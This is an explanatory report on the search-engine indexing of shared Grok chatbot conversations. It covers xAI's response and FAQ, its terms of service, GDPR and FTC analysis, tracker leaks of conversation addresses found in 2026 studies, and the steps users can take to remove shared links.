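| Meta AI, 2025 | Posted to a public feed | By August, that anyone could see the post | Unknown | Later limited the feed to posts its staff had made or approved |
| Claude, 2025 and 2026 | Created a link | In 2026, that anyone with the link could view the chat | About 600 in 2025; at least 200 in 2026 | In 2026, results left Google within days but stayed longer on Bing and Brave |

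xAI gave its users less protection than OpenAI did. A careful ChatGPT user could read the notice, leave the box empty and still send the link. On Grok there was no box and no notice, so even a careful user could not share a conversation without exposing it to crawlers. Soon after the ChatGPT story broke, Digital Digging noted that Grok conversations were visible on Google too. It added that they were quickly being removed, but if so, the removal did not last, because Forbes found hundreds of thousands of them on 20 August.

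The numbers are harder to compare. Grok had about 80 times as many indexed conversations as ChatGPT by site search, but Google's estimate for Grok is less than four times the number of ChatGPT conversations the researcher collected. The second ratio is probably more accurate, because the site search missed most of ChatGPT's pages. However, that ratio compares an estimate with a count of actual conversations.

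The periods also differ, since ChatGPT's option seems to have lasted about three months, while users had been warning about Grok since at least January. Some of Grok's pages came from marketers who wanted Google to list them. Even so, Grok probably had more indexed conversations than ChatGPT, despite having far fewer users. One would expect this difference, because ChatGPT opened a shared conversation to search engines only if its owner ticked a box, while Grok left every shared conversation open to them.

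## xAI's response, its terms and privacy law

xAI's public response consists of the denial on Grok's X account, which Musk endorsed about three weeks before the Forbes report, followed by silence. On the kindest reading, the denial meant that Grok had no box for making a chat searchable. That was true, but only because Grok gave its users no choice.

xAI did not answer Martin, and the BBC approached X but printed no reply. xAI does not appear to have explained the indexing since. Nor does anyone seem to have published a check of whether search engines still list Grok conversations in late 2026. In July 2026 Nolan described Grok's problem as one that had occurred "in the past", but did not report a test.

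### xAI's best defence

The best evidence for xAI is the *Consumer FAQs* (2025) page on its website, dated 12 May 2025. According to the page, pressing "Share" creates a "public share link", which "may be subject to indexing by a search engine" if the user posts it on social media. Someone who had read this would have little reason to complain if a link they posted on X appeared in Google.

The date at the top of the page may be unreliable, because a company can edit a page without changing its date. A copy archived by August 2025 would show whether the warning was there when Forbes published. xAI's June 2025 terms mention the FAQ, so some version of it probably existed by then, but they also state that it is not part of the contract.

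Even if the warning was there, it helps xAI less than it seems to. Just before it, xAI tells users that the link will be accessible to "anyone you choose to share the link with". The woman with back pain would take that to mean her brother, and Lambert would have taken it to mean his team. The only example of indexing xAI gives involves a link posted publicly. The FAQ was accurate if search engines found every address in public posts. But Martin reports that Grok's links were "made available to search engines", and if xAI supplied the addresses itself, the FAQ would have misled even users who read it carefully.

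An early date would also count against xAI in one respect, because it would mean the company knew in May that search engines could index these pages and still did not add the noindex instruction that would have kept the pages out of Google's results.

Carissa Véliz, the Oxford ethicist who had criticised OpenAI's experiment, told the BBC it was "problematic" that nobody had told users their shared chats would appear in search results. xAI's FAQ contained a notice, but the share function carried no warning, as Nolan reported, and few people read an FAQ before sending a link. People had misread OpenAI's notice even though it was in the sharing window, so a notice on a separate page was unlikely to do better.

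xAI has a stronger reply to Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute, who told the BBC that AI chatbots are "a privacy disaster in progress". The indexing affected only conversations that users had shared. Grok also has a Private Chat mode, and xAI promises to delete those conversations within 30 days. This reduces the number of people at risk, but it does little for those whose shared chats revealed the things Rocher listed, such as their full names, mental health or relationships.

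### What users had agreed to

The terms that took effect on 9 June 2025 give xAI a permanent licence to use, for any purpose, what users type and what Grok answers. The company may "publish, display in public forums, list information regarding" this material.

As written, the clause covers the share pages, but it does not distinguish between shared and unshared conversations. If it justified letting search engines index a shared chat, it would also justify publishing a chat the user had never shared. That is hard to reconcile with the assurance in xAI's FAQ that "you control what you choose to share".

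The licence also deals mainly with whether xAI may copy and display text that belongs to the user. Privacy law separately governs whether a company may disclose information about a person. A user cannot waive its protection for someone else, such as a colleague whose illness comes up in the chat.

xAI's terms make it hard for most users to sue, though consumers in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom and Switzerland get better conditions.

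| | General terms | European consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Governing law | Texas | Texas, plus the mandatory protections of the consumer's own country |
| Court | Tarrant County, Texas | Courts in the consumer's own country are also available |
| What xAI may owe | At most $100 or what the user paid, whichever is greater | Losses that were foreseeable or that xAI caused by breaking the terms |
| If a third party sues xAI over the user's chat | The user must cover xAI's costs | The user does not have to cover them |
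| Class actions | Waived | No separate exception, but the home country's mandatory law applies |

Under the general terms, a free user who lost a job over an indexed chat could recover at most $100 and would have to sue in Texas. The terms also waive class actions, and claims this small are rarely worth bringing unless many people combine them.

The clause making users cover xAI's costs could hurt them more. Suppose the woman with back pain had also mentioned her business partner's drinking, and he sued xAI for publishing it. Under the general terms, xAI could try to make her pay for its defence and any damages, even though xAI had chosen to leave the page open to search engines.

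Courts may not enforce all of this, and under the terms several of the limits apply only as far as the law permits. The US Supreme Court has relied on the Federal Arbitration Act to uphold class-action waivers in contracts that send disputes to private arbitration. xAI's terms send disputes to ordinary courts, so those rulings do not directly apply to its waiver.

The terms also give users two years to sue, starting from the event or from when they should have known about it, whichever is earlier. Under that wording, someone whose chat became searchable in January 2025 has until January 2027 to sue, even if they never found out about it.

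The European terms cover only people acting wholly or mainly outside their trade or profession. Clifford is subject to British law but used Grok for his news website, so xAI could argue that these terms do not cover him. His data protection rights do not depend on whether he used Grok for work.

### Whether pressing "share" was enough under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the European Union's main privacy law, and Britain has kept a nearly identical version. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that offer services to people in the EU. xAI would find it hard to deny that it offers such services, because it has written special terms for people in the EU.

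Article 5 of the GDPR requires a company to handle personal data lawfully, fairly and transparently, and to be able to demonstrate that it does. xAI's position looks weak here, because the GDPR also requires companies to explain their data handling in an easily accessible form. The FAQ that xAI could cite in its defence hardly qualifies, since it was on a separate page that users had to look for.

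Under Article 25(2) of the GDPR, a company must not, by default, make personal data accessible "without the individual's intervention to an indefinite number of natural persons". Google search results are open to an indefinite number of people, so the dispute is over whether pressing "share" counted as the user's intervention.

xAI has a respectable argument that it was. Grok conversations were private until the user acted, and the action created a page that anyone with the address could open without logging in. Article 25(2) does not require a second click for search engines. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, reads the rule as requiring an opportunity to intervene before data goes on the open internet. xAI could say that the share button was that opportunity.

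But the woman intervened only to let her brother read the conversation, and he could have read it just as well with a noindex instruction on the page. Article 25(2) also limits default access to data to what each specific purpose requires. Sending a link to a brother does not require a Google listing, so xAI should have excluded search engines unless she asked for them. OpenAI at least asked users about this with a separate box, though the box had faults.

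The EU Court of Justice's ruling in *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023) supports the narrower reading. The court considered when people "manifestly make public" sensitive data about themselves, which removes part of the GDPR's special protection for it. It held that clicking a button such as "Share" is enough only if the person has explicitly chosen, with full knowledge of the facts, to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of people. The ruling concerns Article 9, on health and other sensitive data, so it does not settle what Article 25(2) requires. But the court would probably be reluctant to accept an uninformed click under Article 25(2), since it required full knowledge under Article 9.

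xAI's argument fails more clearly for people whom users merely mentioned, such as the business partner in the example, who never pressed the share button. xAI could reply that its terms make users responsible for what they enter, but a contract between xAI and the user does not remove the partner's rights.

The case against xAI is therefore strong on transparency and fairly good on the default setting, though a regulator would want to know how the search engines obtained the addresses. If they found them all in public posts, xAI could blame whoever posted them, but if xAI gave them a list, it would find it very hard to argue that the user had chosen the audience.

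### Erasure and breach notification

Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have personal data erased in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent on which a company relied. If the company has made the data public, it must also take reasonable steps to tell others processing it that the person wants links and copies erased. For a Grok chat, those others could include search engines and the Internet Archive.

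xAI lets users disable their share links, which goes some way towards meeting this duty. It does not mention in the FAQ whether it then notifies search engines. The right also has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and for some archiving in the public interest, so it would not necessarily reach every copy.

Article 33 of the GDPR fits less well. It requires a company to report a personal data breach to a regulator within 72 hours of becoming aware of it, where feasible, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The GDPR defines such a breach as a failure of security that leads to, among other things, unauthorised disclosure. This doesn't require a hacker, and regulators treat an email sent to the wrong person as a breach. But some security must have failed, and Grok's share pages seem to have worked as xAI built them. xAI has never said whether it meant to keep search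 engines out. If it did, and misconfigured the pages, as may have happened with Claude, the case for applying Article 33 would be stronger.

Regulators can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide annual turnover for violating Articles 5 or 17 of the GDPR, and up to 2% for violating Articles 25 or 33. In each case, a fixed maximum applies instead if it is higher.

### US law and the regulators

The United States has no general equivalent of the GDPR, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive business practices. It asks whether a statement or omission would probably mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. xAI's failure to mention search engines in the share function looks like such an omission. In 2011 the FTC settled with Facebook over information that the company had told users they could keep private and then made public. Facebook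 had made more explicit promises than xAI, though xAI's repeated assurance that "you control what you share" comes fairly close. Individuals cannot sue under the FTC Act and would have to rely on state consumer law.

Forbes, Fortune and the BBC mentioned no investigation or lawsuit over the share pages in their first reports, but those reports appeared within two days of the discovery, too early to show whether one followed. Other inquiries into Grok are easily mistaken for one about the share pages. For example, Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in April 2025, but it concerned the use of Europeans' public posts on X to train Grok.

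### Conversation addresses sent to trackers

In 2026, researchers found another way the address of a Grok conversation could reach outsiders. Many websites load trackers, pieces of code from companies such as Google and Meta that measure visits or help target advertising. A tracker commonly reports the address and title of the page a visitor has open. On a chatbot, the title often summarizes the user's question.

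For *Tracking Conversations* (2026), Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and recorded what their websites sent out. Fifteen chatbots passed a conversation's address or identifier to an outside company. Grok passed an identifier, but the researchers did not see it send the prompt. Seven of the chatbots, including Grok, had a private mode. When the researchers repeated the test in those modes, they found no conversation content or user identity being sent to outsiders.

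*Penny for Your Prompts* (Bekos, Tsouvalas et al., 2027) reports tests of 42 chatbots, run from the eastern United States in May 2026. Grok sent conversation titles to Google, but not the user's email address. By the time of a follow-up experiment, Grok's website had changed and no longer contained the trackers the researchers had found.

A team at the IMDEA Networks Institute in Madrid reported a more serious problem after testing nine assistants in Spain, also in May. According to Zahn's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok*, Grok's shared pages sent Google, Meta and TikTok a screenshot and the latest prompt, along with the link and title. One of the researchers explains in IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* that TikTok's tracker collected the message text from Open Graph metadata, the hidden description that websites provide for link previews. The American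 teams did not test shared pages, which may be why they found less.

On its project website, LeakyLM, the IMDEA team describes Grok links that reached Meta's tracker by default and often worked for anyone who had them. If the brother opened the woman's link on a page with that tracker, Meta could receive a working address for her conversation even though neither of them had posted it.

The researchers have no evidence that the tracking companies read any conversations. In *LeakyLM*, ndurner criticises the project for presenting its findings more dramatically than its evidence supports, and argues that a leaked ChatGPT or Claude address would not give access to the conversation. But ndurner accepts that a leaked address could give access for Grok and some configurations of Perplexity, so the objection does little to weaken the Grok finding.

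These tests cast doubt on another assurance in xAI's FAQ, that it does not share users' data "with third parties for marketing or advertising purposes", because Meta's tracker, the Meta Pixel, is an advertising tool. xAI might argue that it installed the tracker to measure its own advertising and never intended to pass on conversations, but the addresses would still have reached Meta. The tests do not explain the indexing in 2025, since they took place about a year later and Google does not list trackers among the ways its search engine finds pages.

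### Removing a shared conversation

A Grok user can remove shared links by logging in, opening grok.com/share-links and clicking "Remove" beside each one. xAI does not specify whether deleting a conversation also disables its link, so it is safer to remove the link first. xAI says a deleted conversation can take up to 30 days to leave its systems.

Removing a shared link does not immediately remove the search result. Search Engine Journal makes this point about Claude, whose users can disable a link but cannot use the removal tools that Google reserves for a site's owner. Grok users face the same limit. Instead of waiting for Google to crawl the page again, they can use its public form to report that the page has gone or changed, though this affects only Google's results.

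Copies on other websites are harder to deal with. The Internet Archive's copies, the source of the Grok conversations in ShareChat, stay available after xAI disables the originals. A user can ask the Archive to take down a page, but cannot know who has already downloaded it.

Rocher told the BBC that once such conversations leak, they "will stay there forever". That is probably too strong for an ordinary chat about meal plans that nobody copied, but it is sound as advice because no user can check every private collection for copies. Anyone who shared a password or access key should replace it before trying to remove the page, since that makes every surviving copy useless.
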